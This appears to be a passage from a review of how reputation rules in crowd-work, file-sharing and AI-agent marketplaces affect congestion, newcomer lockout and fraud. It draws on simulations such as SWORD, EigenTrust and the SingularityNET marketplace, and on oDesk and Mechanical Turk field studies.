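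SWORD achieved the highest median welfare across the mixes. First-come-first-served came second, well ahead of the three older reputation rules, even though its results had the lowest average quality. The change-tracking rule produced the best quality. The following figures are for an even mix of 250 workers of each type.

| Rule | Time to complete a group of tasks | Tasks per honest worker over the run (capacity 5,000) |
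|---|---|---|
| First-come-first-served | 92% within 1 step | 1,852 |
| SWORD | 85% within 1 step | 4,935 |
| Beta rule | 90% within 8 steps | 520 |
| Familiarity rule | 90% within 14 steps | 784 |
| Change-tracking rule | most take 10 steps | 807 |

The two honest types of worker in this mix could finish 3,750 tasks a step, more than enough for the 2,000 at most that requesters could post. Yet under the three older rules, the average honest worker used only 10% to 16% of its capacity. Under the familiarity and change-tracking rules, some workers got up to 3% of all tasks, 30 times an equal share, while many others got none.

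SWORD applies the same threshold of 0.6 as the three rules that did badly, so the threshold alone can't explain their losses. They lost output because their requesters crowded onto a few of the workers that passed the threshold. When Yu raised V enough, giving reputation more weight, SWORD's welfare fell to about the level of the older rules.

In the SWORD results, honest workers ran at 99% of capacity, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. With the published settings, an idle moderately honest worker with a score of 0.7 has a desirability of 10.4, against 6.2 for an idle honest one, because the moderately honest worker is faster. The moderately honest workers could also have handled all 2,000 tasks by themselves. The simulation may have estimated capacity differently or given reputation more weight than the formula suggests.

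In this experiment, slow work reduced welfare more than missed deadlines did. Only about 1% of task groups missed the 14-step deadline under the Beta rule, and about 10% under the familiarity rule. But requesters wait for one group to finish before posting the next, so a requester whose groups take eight steps posts an eighth as many as one whose groups take a single step. This lowers welfare even if every task is on time. Buyers who post tasks on a fixed schedule and don't mind waiting until the deadline would lose much less.

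First-come-first-served would also lose its second place if failures did enough damage. In the even mix, it gives every worker about the same number of tasks, so half the results are unacceptable and the average task adds 0.3 to welfare. If each failure also did 0.6 of damage, less than the value of one success, that gain would disappear. The older reputation rules would overtake it at some lower level of damage.

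Yu also ran the five rules as separate platforms and let requesters and workers divide their time among them. Requesters spent more than half their time on the SWORD platform in every worker mix with up to 80% honest types, and the next-largest share on the first-come-first-served platform. When all the workers were honest types, SWORD and first-come-first-served produced similar welfare because there was little for a reputation score to detect.

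The test of DRAFT had 100 workers, 1,000 requesters and a threshold of two-thirds. Its deadlines were tighter, at one to three steps, and lateness was the main problem. When workers accepted every request, only 23.73% of the tasks they completed were on time, and a few took almost the whole run. With DRAFT, workers finished every task they accepted on time. This comparison somewhat overstates DRAFT's benefit, because the figure covers only accepted tasks, and a requester that every worker refuses must try again in a later step.

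### The load at which the gap appears

The thesis varies the mix of workers but not the load. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2014), in *Reputation-aware Task Allocation for Human Trustees*, varied the number of requests from 25% to 200% of what the workers could successfully complete, the same limit as in de Véricourt and Zhou's call-centre model. They compared six rules, each with 100 workers. One was a new rule for workers, RATA-NL, under which a worker with Q tasks waiting accepts up to

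Ψ/Q − 1/(τR)

new ones, rounded down and within its capacity. R is the pay per task and Ψ is the worker's eagerness to work.

Up to a load of 100%, the six rules were within about 15% of one another on welfare, and overload caused few failures except under DRAFT. Above that load, RATA-NL and DRAFT outperformed the other rules because their workers could refuse tasks they had no time to do. Under a rule that always chose the most trusted worker, the share of acceptable results fell by as much as 45 percentage points as load rose. DRAFT did worst at low loads, where it turned work away and concentrated tasks on reputable workers even though the workers had capacity for every task.

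In the thesis, by contrast, the gap was already large when demand was about half the capacity of the two honest types, probably because requesters' choices converged more strongly than in the 2014 simulation. There, requesters that looked for the most trusted worker relied on their own experience, so they could have different favorites. Most of the other rules chose workers at random, with better odds for those with higher scores, which also spread the work. The welfare measures differ too. Yu and colleagues add up the logarithm of one plus each worker's income, so extra work for a busy worker counts for less than the same work for an idle one, and differences in total output look smaller.

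Yu and colleagues based two of the six rules on a field study of 122 software engineering students, who worked in 20 teams and divided 733 tasks among themselves over eight weeks. In teams that assigned tasks by past performance, members with high reputations received an average of 1.93% of the tasks and those with medium reputations 1.24%. In teams that divided work evenly, members received an average of 1.65%. The students therefore favored good performers much less strongly than the most extreme simulated requesters, although the shares of highly rated members varied widely.

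### What the cycle depends on

The thesis's reputation rules assume that requesters choose independently and ignore each worker's queue. *Empirical Analysis of Reputation-aware Task Delegation by Humans from a Multi-agent Game* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2015) provides a way to separate these assumptions. Over a year, more than 400 people played a game in which each player assigned tasks to a team of simulated programmers, with no other requester competing for that team. Players could consider both the programmers' reputations and their workloads. Those who reported giving more tasks to programmers based only on high reputation still overloaded some of them, so congestion doesn't require many independent requesters. Players who combined reputation with load balancing lost the least to delays, while load balancing alone did poorly at medium and high loads. The players chose and reported their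 own strategies, so skill may explain some of the difference.

Reputation can be very useful when one party carefully assigns all the work. Tarable, Nordio and colleagues (2016), in *The Importance of Worker Reputation Information in Microtask-Based Crowd Work Systems*, tested an algorithm that assigns tasks to workers step by step, using estimates of their reputations. Even largely inaccurate estimates greatly improved the results. Independent buyers are harder to help. Showing them workers' queues would give them the information they lack, but if many see the same short queue at once, they may all join it.

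The cycle also depends on a single score that treats lateness as poor quality. With separate scores for quality and punctuality, an overloaded worker would keep its high quality score. However, in Yu's model, bad ratings for lateness eventually drive requesters away from an overloaded worker. If requesters looked only at quality, they would keep sending work to the same worker and its queue would grow even longer. Requesters would therefore need an up-to-date signal of workload as well as the two scores. Prices could provide one, but workers in the model can't charge more when they are busy.

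Yu accepts that the older assumption of unlimited capacity is "generally valid" in markets made up entirely of software agents that offer digital services, and presents the cycle as a problem for markets with human workers. Konorski's *Trust Dynamics Analysis of CTR Scheme Subversion under Virtual Anonymity* makes a more useful distinction for AI agents. A high reputation can backfire on an agent when all its customers draw on one shared pool of resources, but not when it reserves separate resources for each. An AI agent with a fixed quota of execution time, like those that Dey and Viradecha found on Agentverse, has a shared pool. An agent whose owner starts a new copy for every buyer comes close to reserving separate resources.

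Konorski refers to Yu's work but models agents that choose partners without regard to reputation, and Tarable and colleagues study a different assignment problem, so neither repeats the simulations. Yu's group has mostly extended the model. For example, *Efficient Task Sub-Delegation for Crowdsourcing*, by Yu, Miao and colleagues, adds workers who pass tasks on to others. The game with human players is the most independent check among these studies. It supports the claim that choosing by reputation alone overloads good workers, but it doesn't test whether their ratings then fall and recover in the cycle that Yu describes.

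## File sharing and a simulated agent marketplace: three ways to choose among rated sellers

The results of Yu's main experiment depended heavily on the choice among workers who passed the threshold. EigenTrust, a 2003 reputation method for file-sharing networks, and a marketplace that researchers simulated in 2019 together cover three rules for choosing a seller: always taking the highest-rated one, choosing at random among those above a threshold, and choosing at random in proportion to reputation. Under the proportional rule, a seller with a score of 0.8 is twice as likely to get a task as one with a score of 0.4.

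### How EigenTrust computes trust

In the file-sharing networks of the early 2000s, people downloaded files from one another's computers, or "peers". Some peers, whose owners were anonymous, offered viruses or decoy files. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed giving each peer a single trust score based on all the other peers' experiences with it.

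Each peer i counts its good downloads from peer j and subtracts the bad ones, which gives a net count s(i,j). It then turns the counts into shares:

c(i,j) = max(s(i,j), 0) / sum over all peers k of max(s(i,k), 0)

Suppose a peer has a net count of 6 for B, 2 for C and −3 for D. It gives B 0.75 of its trust, C 0.25 and D nothing. To judge a peer it has never used, it can ask the peers it trusts and weight each answer by that trust. If it goes on to ask their trusted peers, and so on, it ends up with the same scores as everyone else. In mathematical terms these scores are the principal eigenvector of the matrix of shares, hence the name. The network finds them by repeating one step:

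new score of i = (1 − a) × [sum over all peers j of c(j,i) × score of j] + a × p(i)

Here p(i) is positive only for a few peers that the network's designers already trust, and the constant a sets their weight. Without these trusted peers, a group of dishonest peers that rated only one another highly could keep any trust it received. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds. *TrustFlow* (2026) adapts this kind of calculation to marketplaces of AI agents and replaces the single score with separate scores for different subjects.

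EigenTrust scores rise with volume as well as quality. A peer that has sent someone 90 good files and 10 bad ones has a net count of 80, so it gets ten times as much of that person's trust as a peer that has sent 8 good files and no bad ones. The Beta formula would give the two almost equal scores, 0.89 and 0.90.

### Downloads from the most trusted peer

When people use such scores to choose whom to download from, peers that upload more earn more trust and so get chosen for more uploads. Kamvar and colleagues tested how strong this effect is in a network of 20 honest peers. Each peer accidentally sent a bad file 5% of the time, so all were equally reliable, but they differed in how many files they shared and how long they stayed online.

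When users always chose the most trusted peer that had the file, one peer was on course to serve "virtually all queries that it is able to answer". A different peer dominated in each run, which suggests that an early lead mattered more than any lasting advantage. When users chose in proportion to trust, the peer that had dominated under the first rule served 8% of downloads, where an equal share would have been 5%. Every peer's load was then close to what it would have been if users had ignored trust.

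The two rules were equally good at avoiding bad files. This makes sense in a network where honest peers are about equally reliable and cheats have almost no trust, because both rules then avoid the cheats, and choosing carefully among the honest peers helps little.

Kamvar and colleagues reported shares of uploads but no waiting times or deadlines. The queue model from the ten-agent example gives a rough idea of how such shares could affect delays in a marketplace. Suppose 20 agents can each finish one task an hour on average, ten tasks arrive each hour, and each is due in three hours. An agent with 5% of the tasks finishes 78% of them on time. An agent with 8% finishes 45% on time, and one with more than 10% falls steadily behind. So even the mild imbalance under proportional choice could make a popular agent late, unless it turned work away.

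*Limited Reputation Sharing in P2P Systems* (Marti and Garcia-Molina, 2004) found a similar pattern in a larger simulated network of 1,000 peers, 30% of them malicious. Choosing the best-rated peer led to slightly fewer bad downloads than choosing in proportion to ratings, but the busiest honest peer carried more than ten times the average load, almost twice the maximum under proportional choice. The imbalance was milder than in EigenTrust, probably because peers relied mainly on their own experience and so had different favorites.

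The busiest peers also shared the most files, around 38,000 each. Marti and Garcia-Molina note that if such peers also have more bandwidth, sending them extra traffic may make better use of the network. Where the load does need spreading, a system can also change the scores and keep the same selection rule. In *Absolute Trust* (2016), one peer's gain in trust doesn't lower the scores of others. Users still picked the most trusted peer, but the simulated load was more even than under the other systems compared.

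### A share of downloads for peers with no reputation

A new peer in EigenTrust starts with a score of zero, so proportional choice alone would never pick it. Kamvar and colleagues gave each download a 10% chance of coming from a peer with a score of zero. They chose 10% from experience, as a compromise between letting new peers prove themselves and limiting malicious peers' chances to send bad files.

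Reserving some tasks for newcomers is a simple answer to newcomer lockout. In the ten-agent market, a 10% reserve would set aside 0.6 tasks an hour, so a lone newcomer would get the three tasks it needs to pass the 0.8 threshold in about five hours. But if someone registered 19 fake agents alongside it, the newcomer would wait about 100 hours, and the fake agents would get 95% of the reserve. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes a simulation, not yet run, that would measure how much of such a reserve attackers capture.

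EigenTrust makes this problem worse because it turns negative counts into zeros. A peer that everyone has caught cheating then has the same score as one that nobody has tried, and both draw on the reserve. A marketplace that distinguished between them could limit the reserve to agents without a record, although a cheater could still register again under a new name.

Marti and Garcia-Molina handled newcomers differently. Their system discarded any peer rated below 0.2, but it exempted new peers and started them at 0.3, so under proportional choice a newcomer was picked about a third as often as a peer with a perfect record. When malicious peers could change identities freely, the researchers cut the starting rating to zero. With 40% of peers malicious, users still had to download about 4.5 files to get a valid one, compared with about 2 when identities were fixed and 42.5 when peers were chosen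 at random.

### A marketplace with cheats

Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues compared all three selection rules in one simulation in *A Reputation System for Multi-Agent Marketplaces* (2019). They worked for the SingularityNET Foundation, which had its own marketplace for AI services. Their model had 900 buyers and 100 sellers who traded daily for six months, and a fifth of the agents were cheats. Honest sellers varied in quality, averaging 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Honest buyers rated cheats at zero, while the cheats made many cheap purchases from one another and left top ratings.

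To counter the fake ratings, the system weighted each rating by the amount paid, so faking a reputation took real spending. The protection depended on how much cheats spent compared with honest agents. Honest agents spent more than 200 times as much as cheats in the "healthy" market, 75 to 200 times as much in the "semi-healthy" market, and less than 75 times as much in the "unhealthy" market.

Buyers stayed with sellers they liked and used the selection rule only to find new ones. Each cell below gives the share of honest buyers' spending that went to cheats, followed by the change in buyers' average satisfaction compared with having no reputation system.

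| Market | No reputation system | Highest-rated seller | In proportion to reputation | Random above a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.04% | 0.02%, +11% | 0.03%, +1% | 0.04%, +12% |
| Semi-healthy | 0.04% | 0.03%, +11% | 0.04%, +2% | 0.52%, +11% |
| Unhealthy | 0.04% | 0.09%, +9% | 0.06%, no change | 1.05%, +8% |

Even without a reputation system, fraud cost honest buyers only $400 of every $1 million they spent. The best rule in the healthy market saved them $200 of that. Most of the gain in satisfaction came from finding better honest sellers.

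The threshold failed worst, raising losses about 26-fold in the unhealthy market because cheats bought their way past it. About a third of the sellers rated as honest in that run were cheats, and choosing at random among sellers above the threshold gave a cheat who barely passed the same chance as the best honest seller. Buyers' average satisfaction can hide a growing fraud problem like this one. It still rose here because the threshold also removed many mediocre honest sellers.

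Proportional choice barely improved satisfaction in any market, probably because it is good at avoiding agents with scores near zero but hardly distinguishes a good agent from a very good one. In the ten-agent example, with Beta scores of 0.94 and 0.79, it would give the three trusted agents 34% of the tasks, compared with 30% under first-come-first-served, and raise the success rate only from 84.5% to 85.1%. It is better for newcomers, though, since one with a Beta score of 0.5 would get 5.6% of the tasks without any reserve, enough for three tasks in about nine hours.

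The rules also affected sellers' scores. Kolonin and colleagues used a score of 40% to separate cheats from honest sellers. In the healthy market, 82% of honest sellers scored above 40% under proportional choice, 62% under the threshold rule, and only 32% when buyers took the highest-rated seller. In that last case, a buyer who filtered at 40% would have rejected about two-thirds of the honest sellers, mostly because few people had bought from them.

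### How the gain depended on the settings

The operator of the 2019 system chose how quickly scores changed. At each update,

new score = C × old score + (1 − C) × score from the latest ratings

The higher C is, the more slowly the system reacts. The table shows losses to cheats in a separate experiment, where new agents started with a score of 0.5. Without a reputation system, losses in that experiment were 0.06%.

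| Market | C = 0.1 | C = 0.5 | C = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| Semi-healthy | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.07% |
| Unhealthy | 0.48% | 0.08% | 0.08% |

The fastest setting halved losses in the healthy market and multiplied them by eight in the unhealthy one, presumably because a burst of fake ratings could lift a cheat's score within a day. In the unhealthy market with C = 0.5, lowering the starting score from 0.5 to 0.1 also raised losses, from 0.08% to 1.32%.

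Across the settings in this experiment, satisfaction rose by 4% to 6% in the healthy market, 5% to 7% in the semi-healthy one and 1% to 6% in the unhealthy one. Buyers apparently chose in proportion to reputation here too, but that rule raised satisfaction by only 0% to 2% in the experiment that compared selection rules. Differences of a few percentage points between runs may therefore mean little, but the gap of about ten points between proportional choice and the other two rules is harder to dismiss.

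When half the goods had a weekly surge in buying, daily score updates raised losses in the unhealthy market from 0.07% to 0.36%, while weekly updates lowered them to 0.05%.

An earlier, simpler simulation shows that filtering can make reputation scores less accurate even when it reduces losses. Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues (2019), in *A Reputation System for Marketplaces*, had buyers choose at random among sellers with scores of at least 40%. In a healthy market with ratings weighted by payment, the filter cut losses from 1.1% to 0.1%. With unweighted ratings it had no effect. In a semi-healthy market it cut losses only to 0.7%, and the correlation between sellers' scores and their honesty fell from 0.99 to 0.63 once buyers used the scores to choose. Buyers who avoid suspected cheats don't rate them, so the system gets less evidence about who the cheats are. Scores stay accurate only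 if some buyers take a chance on doubtful sellers, which is a second reason for a reserve like EigenTrust's.

### Sellers with unlimited capacity

The 2019 marketplace limits how much a buyer can shop in a day but not how much a seller can sell, and it has no queues or deadlines. The highest-rated seller can therefore serve every buyer who wants it, and the 11% gain from choosing that seller involves no delay. In Yu's simulation, where workers had limited capacity, crowding onto the best-rated workers lost more than it gained. The marketplace results are evidence about fraud and the quality of completed purchases, but they don't measure the effects of congestion. The satisfaction measure also leaves out purchases that never happen, because it averages ratings of completed ones.

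The 2019 simulation also didn't include sellers joining and leaving at realistic rates. Kolonin and colleagues warned that choosing only the top-rated seller can close a market to newcomers and eventually lower satisfaction.

*A Reputation System for Market Security and Equity* (Kolonin, Duong and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up, gave some support to that worry. It simulated a market in which 90% of agents both bought and sold, as businesses do when they trade with one another. The earlier ranking of the rules reversed, with satisfaction averaging 0.89 under proportional choice and 0.76 when buyers took the highest-rated seller. The researchers attribute the higher satisfaction to broader participation and better knowledge of what each seller offers. But the simulation now also weighted each rating by the rater's own reputation, which could have strengthened an early lead, and the paper doesn't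 separate the two explanations.

Inequity, measured as the Gini coefficient of each agent's trade divided by its quality, was also lower under proportional choice, at 0.26 against 0.43. Proportional choice has a built-in advantage on this measure because it gives each seller trade in proportion to its quality if scores track quality.

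## Human online labour platforms: newcomers, busy sellers and rating thresholds

Online freelance and crowd-work platforms provide evidence of how real buyers and sellers behave. Researchers have run large field experiments on them to study two of the problems that appear in the simulations: newcomers have no ratings, and good sellers have too much work.

### Newcomers who get a first rating

In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2013; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014), Pallais studied how newcomers were shut out of work on oDesk, a freelance platform that is now part of Upwork. Newcomers could apply for jobs, but buyers rarely hired them. Those in the study had sent an average of about 23 applications each without getting any work.

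Pallais argues that buyers hire too few newcomers because the buyer who tries one out pays for information that benefits others. Suppose hiring and managing any worker costs a buyer 5, and a newcomer's work is worth 4 on average. Trying a newcomer then loses the buyer 1. If there is a 30% chance that the newcomer's work is worth 10, a single later job adds an expected surplus of 1.5 (0.3 × 5), which makes the trial worthwhile for the market as a whole. But the first buyer doesn't receive this gain, because the rating is public and other buyers bid up the newcomer's pay. The newcomer would pay to be tried out, but oDesk didn't allow negative wages.

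To test this, Pallais invited low-paid data-entry workers to apply for a ten-hour job copying census records into a spreadsheet. She randomly hired 952 of the 3,767 applicants who asked for $3 an hour or less. About three-quarters of those hired had never had a job on oDesk. She rated their work from one to five, matching the platform's usual distribution of ratings. Half the hired workers could receive only a routine comment ("It was a pleasure working with [x]"). The other half, if they scored at least four, also got a public comment describing their speed, accuracy and punctuality.

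Over the next two months, 30% of newcomers in the routine-comment group found other work on oDesk, compared with 12% of newcomers whom Pallais had not hired. They earned an average of $27, compared with $10. Workers who already had a record gained nothing measurable from one more ordinary rating. Detailed comments raised the share of these workers who found work from 53% to 69% and their average earnings from $101 to $187. For newcomers, the detailed comments added little to the effect of the job itself.

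The timing suggests that the ratings, rather than the hiring itself, helped these workers find more work. Other buyers could see that the workers had been hired as soon as the job began, but the ratings appeared nine to eleven days later. During the week of the job, the hired workers were no more likely than the rest to get work elsewhere. They became more likely to do so in the week after the ratings appeared.

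Buyers also seem to have punished lateness, much as Yu's simulated requesters did. Among workers rated four or five, a comment disclosing a missed deadline cut earnings over the next two months by an average of $35, compared with earnings of $54 in the comparison group. Disclosing poor speed or accuracy had no clear effect, but buyers had to click to read that part of most comments.

The hired workers could have taken jobs from others, so Pallais also estimated the effect on total employment by comparing oDesk's 74 job categories. The experiment added many newly rated workers to some categories, such as data entry, and hardly any to others, such as game development. Employment rose more in the categories that gained many, by an estimated 950 hours a week in all. The hired workers did about 1,010 extra hours a week, so they displaced little of anyone else's work.

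Over six months the additional work paid about $52,000, and buyers gained roughly another $2,800. Pallais compared these gains with the value of the workers' time, in the additional jobs and in the experiment, and about five minutes of management time for each person hired. The census data was of no use to anyone. Even under her most cautious assumptions, the benefits exceeded the costs by more than $2,700.

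This estimate is less reliable than the results for individual workers because Pallais did not randomly choose which categories to affect. She allowed for each category's earlier trend, but the categories may still have been growing at different rates for other reasons. Hourly pay also fell in the affected categories, which probably moved some income from established workers to buyers without changing collective welfare.

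Pallais's experiment is still the best evidence from a real market that shutting out newcomers reduces output, and it supports reserving some tasks for them, as EigenTrust does with downloads. It also shows why the marketplace itself may have to pay for those tasks. Pallais spent an average of $16.64 on each worker hired, and after six months each had earned about $66 more than they otherwise would have, but none of that money went back to Pallais.

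### Requests to sellers who are already busy

Buyers on oDesk could also invite particular workers to apply for a job, but many of these invitations went to workers who had no time for it. Horton (2019), in *Buyer uncertainty about seller capacity*, found that these workers were more likely to turn buyers down, and that fewer jobs were filled as a result. In slides on the study, Horton shows that the same worker accepted a smaller share of invitations in periods when they worked longer hours or received more invitations, so the pattern can't just mean that sought-after workers are choosier.

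Buyers who were refused invited and interviewed more people to find a replacement, but this did not fully make up for the refusal. Comparing them with other buyers could overstate the harm, because workers may turn down buyers who don't seem serious, and some refused buyers would probably have hired nobody anyway. Horton therefore used time zones, which affect whether a worker accepts but have nothing to do with how serious the buyer is. When it is mid-morning in Miami, it is early evening in Lahore and late evening in Manila, so a worker in Lahore is more likely to be awake to receive an invitation than one in Manila.

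In an earlier version of the study, *Misdirected search effort in a matching market* (2014), Horton used this type of analysis to estimate that a refusal lowers the chance of a hire by as much as 67 percentage points. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The slides describe the time-zone estimate as imprecise, and it covers buyers who had sent only one invitation, within an hour of posting the job. These buyers had the most to lose from a refusal.

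Yu's simulated workers accepted every request and then delivered late. Freelancers on oDesk can decline requests, so the same crowding leaves jobs undone.

Busy workers have little reason to say that they are busy. Declining an invitation has almost no downside for them, and an outside offer can help them negotiate with another client. The platform therefore let workers state their availability on their profiles. At first this worked well. Workers who reported plenty of time received more invitations, turned down fewer of them, quoted lower prices and were more likely to be hired. Horton roughly estimated the potential gain in market surplus at up to 6%.

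The gain did not last. Years later, Filippas, Horton and colleagues found that nearly everyone on the same platform now claimed to have time (*Costly Capacity Signaling Increases Matching Efficiency*, 2025).

| Stated availability | Share of workers when the feature was new | Share of workers before mid-2021 | Invitations accepted before mid-2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30 hours a week | 45% | 88.6% | 37.9% |
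| Less than 30 hours a week | 33% | 4.2% | 25.2% |
| As needed | 22% | 7.3% | 37.8% |

Workers had also stopped updating the setting. By the end, only about 0.6% changed it in a given month.

In 2021 the platform tried charging for the signal. Workers in some technical fields could rent an "available now" badge for two of the platform's coins a week, or about 30 cents. The badge did not affect search rankings, and only a randomly chosen half of the 84,425 buyers in the experiment could see it. Compared with the other half, buyers who could see the badge sent 9.7% more invitations to workers who had it and no fewer to workers who didn't. They also made 2.6% more contracts.

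Even a fee this small appears to have deterred many workers who had no time, because an invitation is worth little to someone who will probably decline it. Two years later, workers still received about 50% more invitations on days with the badge than on days without it.

The workers who rented badges were busier than the others. In the three months before the experiment they averaged 0.52 contracts each, compared with 0.30 for the rest, yet they accepted a larger share of their invitations (53% against 44%). Filippas and colleagues point out that a rule sending work to whoever looked least busy would probably have made the problem worse. A count of current jobs is a poor measure of spare capacity unless the platform also knows how much each seller can handle.

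The increase in contracts is evidence about the total number of jobs filled, but it may overstate the effect of showing the badge to every buyer. Both groups of buyers hired from the same pool of workers. If a buyer who saw the badge hired a worker who would otherwise have gone to a buyer in the other group, the gap between the groups widened without more jobs being filled overall. The experiment also counted contracts, which can still end in late or poor work.

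### Approval thresholds on Mechanical Turk

Amazon Mechanical Turk, the crowd-work site on which Yu based his main experiment, has the most familiar hard threshold. A requester can restrict a task to workers with a minimum approval rate, the share of a worker's past submissions that requesters accepted. Academic researchers who run surveys there often require 95%.

The threshold used to improve data quality a great deal. In *Reputation as a Sufficient Condition for Data Quality on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2014), Eyal Peer, Joachim Vosgerau and Alessandro Acquisti compared workers with approval rates above 95% to workers with lower rates. Workers above 95% rarely failed attention-check questions and gave better data. Among these workers, those who had done the most tasks gave the best data.

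Peer, David Rothschild and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality of Platforms and Panels for Online Behavioral Research*, found very low data quality on Mechanical Turk even with approval filters in place, while two competing services did well. By the early 2020s, the approval rate had become a weaker guide than before, as had the free availability setting on the freelance platform.

Mechanical Turk gives workers an approval rate of 100% until they have submitted 100 tasks, whereas the Beta formula with a low starting score gives newcomers a low rating. An approval threshold alone therefore lets every newcomer in. Many researchers also require a minimum number of approved tasks, which locks newcomers out.

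In *Tapped Out or Barely Tapped?* (2019), Jonathan Robinson, Cheskie Rosenzweig and colleagues estimated that Mechanical Turk had at least 250,000 workers worldwide and found that most of its American workers in any year were new. Common reputation requirements shut many of these people out, so researchers kept recruiting the same experienced minority and then worried that their participants were too familiar with the questionnaires. Robinson and colleagues tested a way of recruiting inexperienced workers and found that it didn't reduce data quality. In that case, the experience requirement excluded people who could have done the work, with little benefit.

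Even with a rating threshold, a survey of 200 people can fill quickly from a pool of several thousand. Researchers who need 5,000 people, or a rare group such as left-handed nurses, may have to wait or lower their requirements.

### When reputation concentrates freelance jobs

*Reputation systems and recruitment in online labor markets* (Lukac and Grow, 2020) uses a simulation to study when reputation concentrates freelance jobs among a few people. The simulated market has 120 freelancers and 200 jobs, offered one at a time. Between two and ten randomly chosen freelancers bid for each job. A freelancer's reputation, on a scale from 1 to 100, rises with both talent and the number of jobs completed, so winning work makes it easier to win more.

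The employer picks the applicant with the best combination of reputation and price. The weight on reputation is

weight = e^(γz) / (1 + e^(γz))

where z is the job's difficulty, measured from the midpoint of a 100-point scale, and γ represents how little employers know about applicants. When γ is close to zero, reputation and price get equal weight for every job. When γ is high, employers go almost entirely by reputation for hard jobs and by price for easy ones. With γ = 0.061, for example, a job of difficulty 75 puts 82% of the weight on reputation, and one of difficulty 25 puts 18% on it.

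Lukac and Grow found that the market was most unequal when employers were well informed, though they had expected the opposite. Freelancers with high reputations then got up to ten times as many jobs as those with low ones, and 37% to 41% of freelancers got no work. When employers were poorly informed and applicants could see each other's bids, those with weak reputations undercut the rest, the ratio fell to about 1.5, and about 20% got no work. With poorly informed employers and sealed bids, the ratio was slightly above 3, and about 28% got no work.

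If employers had given out the 200 jobs at random, about 19% of the 120 freelancers would have got none. The open auction with a high γ left a share close to that without work, while the well-informed market left out about twice as many people.

The surprising result may be partly due to the units. The employer's formula, as published, combines reputation on the 100-point scale with bids measured in standard deviations. At equal weights, a lead of three reputation points outweighs a price advantage of two standard deviations. If the simulation used these scales, its "well-informed" employers chose by reputation for nearly every job, and a high γ spread the work because it let employers choose by price on the easy jobs.

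Read that way, the model still implies that reputation concentrates work most when buyers rely on it for every job, including those that almost anyone could do. In hiring data that Lukac and Grow collected from a real platform, reputation improved an applicant's chances more for Python programming jobs than for typing jobs. This suggests that buyers already rely on reputation less for simpler work, though the comparison covers only 107 jobs.

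The model can't show whether concentration reduces output, because freelancers complete all 200 jobs in every run and are never too busy or late. It also doesn't record the quality of the work, so employers in the well-informed market might have got better results.

### Trade with and without ratings

Removing reputation systems altogether could do more harm than concentration does. In laboratory markets, Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Axel Ockenfels (2004) compared strangers who traded without feedback, strangers who could see feedback, and partners who traded repeatedly. Feedback increased trust and made trade among strangers more efficient, although repeated trade with the same partner worked best. The finding concerns total gains from trade when traders are tempted to cheat, a temptation that neither Horton's study nor the freelance simulation includes.

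A large field experiment found no such gain. *Can Social Networks Substitute for Reputation Systems?* (Holtz, Dow and Aral) studied a marketplace for mostly second-hand goods inside a large social network. The marketplace added ratings in 2017 and 2018, first in 25 randomly selected US states and later in 24 others. The ratings had no statistically significant effect on the number of visitors, items posted or conversations between buyers and sellers, or on how concentrated the selling was. For items posted, the plausible range was from a fall of 2.9% to a rise of 2.3%.

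Holtz and colleagues suggest that buyers already had enough information to judge a seller, because they could see the seller's real profile and any mutual friends. They caution against applying the result to anonymous markets. The ratings were also easy to miss, because they appeared only on a separate profile page in the mobile app and sellers could hide them. Users left a rating less than 3% of the time.

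The test was also short. In 19 of the 25 early states, ratings arrived only four weeks before they reached the later states, which left little time for reputations to form. The estimated effects on trade grew the longer ratings were in place, but not by enough to rule out chance. Since 89% of sellers posted ten items or fewer in more than five months, few could have built the sort of record that attracts many buyers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether reputation concentrates work among full-time sellers.

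### Sellers that are software

Each of these problems could be milder or worse with AI agents than with freelancers. A trial job that took one of Pallais's workers up to ten hours might take an agent minutes and cost a few cents, so a marketplace could test far more newcomers. But registering a hundred agents is also much easier than recruiting a hundred people. About 18% of the workers Pallais hired never returned the file or logged any hours, and a reserve for new agents could attract a much larger share of entrants who only want the trial payment.

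Finding a capable worker through a trial is more valuable when that worker can be copied. When Pallais found a capable typist, the market gained one person's working hours. The owner of a capable AI agent may be able to run many copies, all described by the same rating. However, owners can also copy established agents, which leaves less unmet demand for newcomers. A rating may also become outdated suddenly if the owner replaces the underlying model, whereas a typist's accuracy changes slowly.

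The speed of AI agents should reduce the losses that Horton measured, because an overloaded agent can refuse a request in a fraction of a second at any hour, and the buyer's agent can then try the next candidate immediately. This helps only if agents refuse work they can't finish on time. An agent that gains from having more offers has the same reason as a freelancer to claim to be available, and it can tell every buyer in the market so automatically. A small charge for claiming to be available might work for agents too, provided the charge is large compared with what an unwanted request is worth to the agent.

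The social network result is the least likely to apply to open agent marketplaces. A buyer there usually has no mutual friends to consult, and an owner can abandon an agent's identity far more easily than a person can abandon a social media account used for years. Buyers therefore depend more on ratings, so both the benefits and the side effects of ratings are likely to be larger.

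## Simulated labour markets of AI agents

A fair test of reputation filters would run the same market of language-model agents twice, once with a minimum reputation score and once with first-come-first-served assignment, and count the tasks finished on time in each run. A search of research preprints found no such experiment. Some experiments, such as *House Rules*, remove reviews from a market, which tests whether reputation is useful but not how strictly to apply it. Others combine ratings with limited capacity but provide much more evidence about concentration than about lateness.

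*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) is one of the studies closest to this topic. It simulates 50 AI agents, each choosing among 20 rated freight carriers on behalf of a shipper every day for 30 days. The agents run on commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each carrier can take a fixed number of loads a day. A load goes to the shipper's first choice if that carrier has room, and otherwise to the second choice, then the third. Reviews of completed shipments determine the ratings, and prices adjust daily to excess demand.

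The shippers settled on a single favorite on the first day, whatever information they had. In Yu's simulation, crowding built up as scores rose, but these shippers agreed before the market could have produced much of a record. The study attributes the way concentration grew largely to overlap between the sets of carriers that shippers considered. A threshold could add to this overlap by giving every shipper the same short list. Suppose each of the 50 shippers has one load, all of them consider only the same three carriers, and a carrier can take five loads a day. Those three carriers take 15 loads and leave 35 waiting, although all 20 carriers together could have taken 100.

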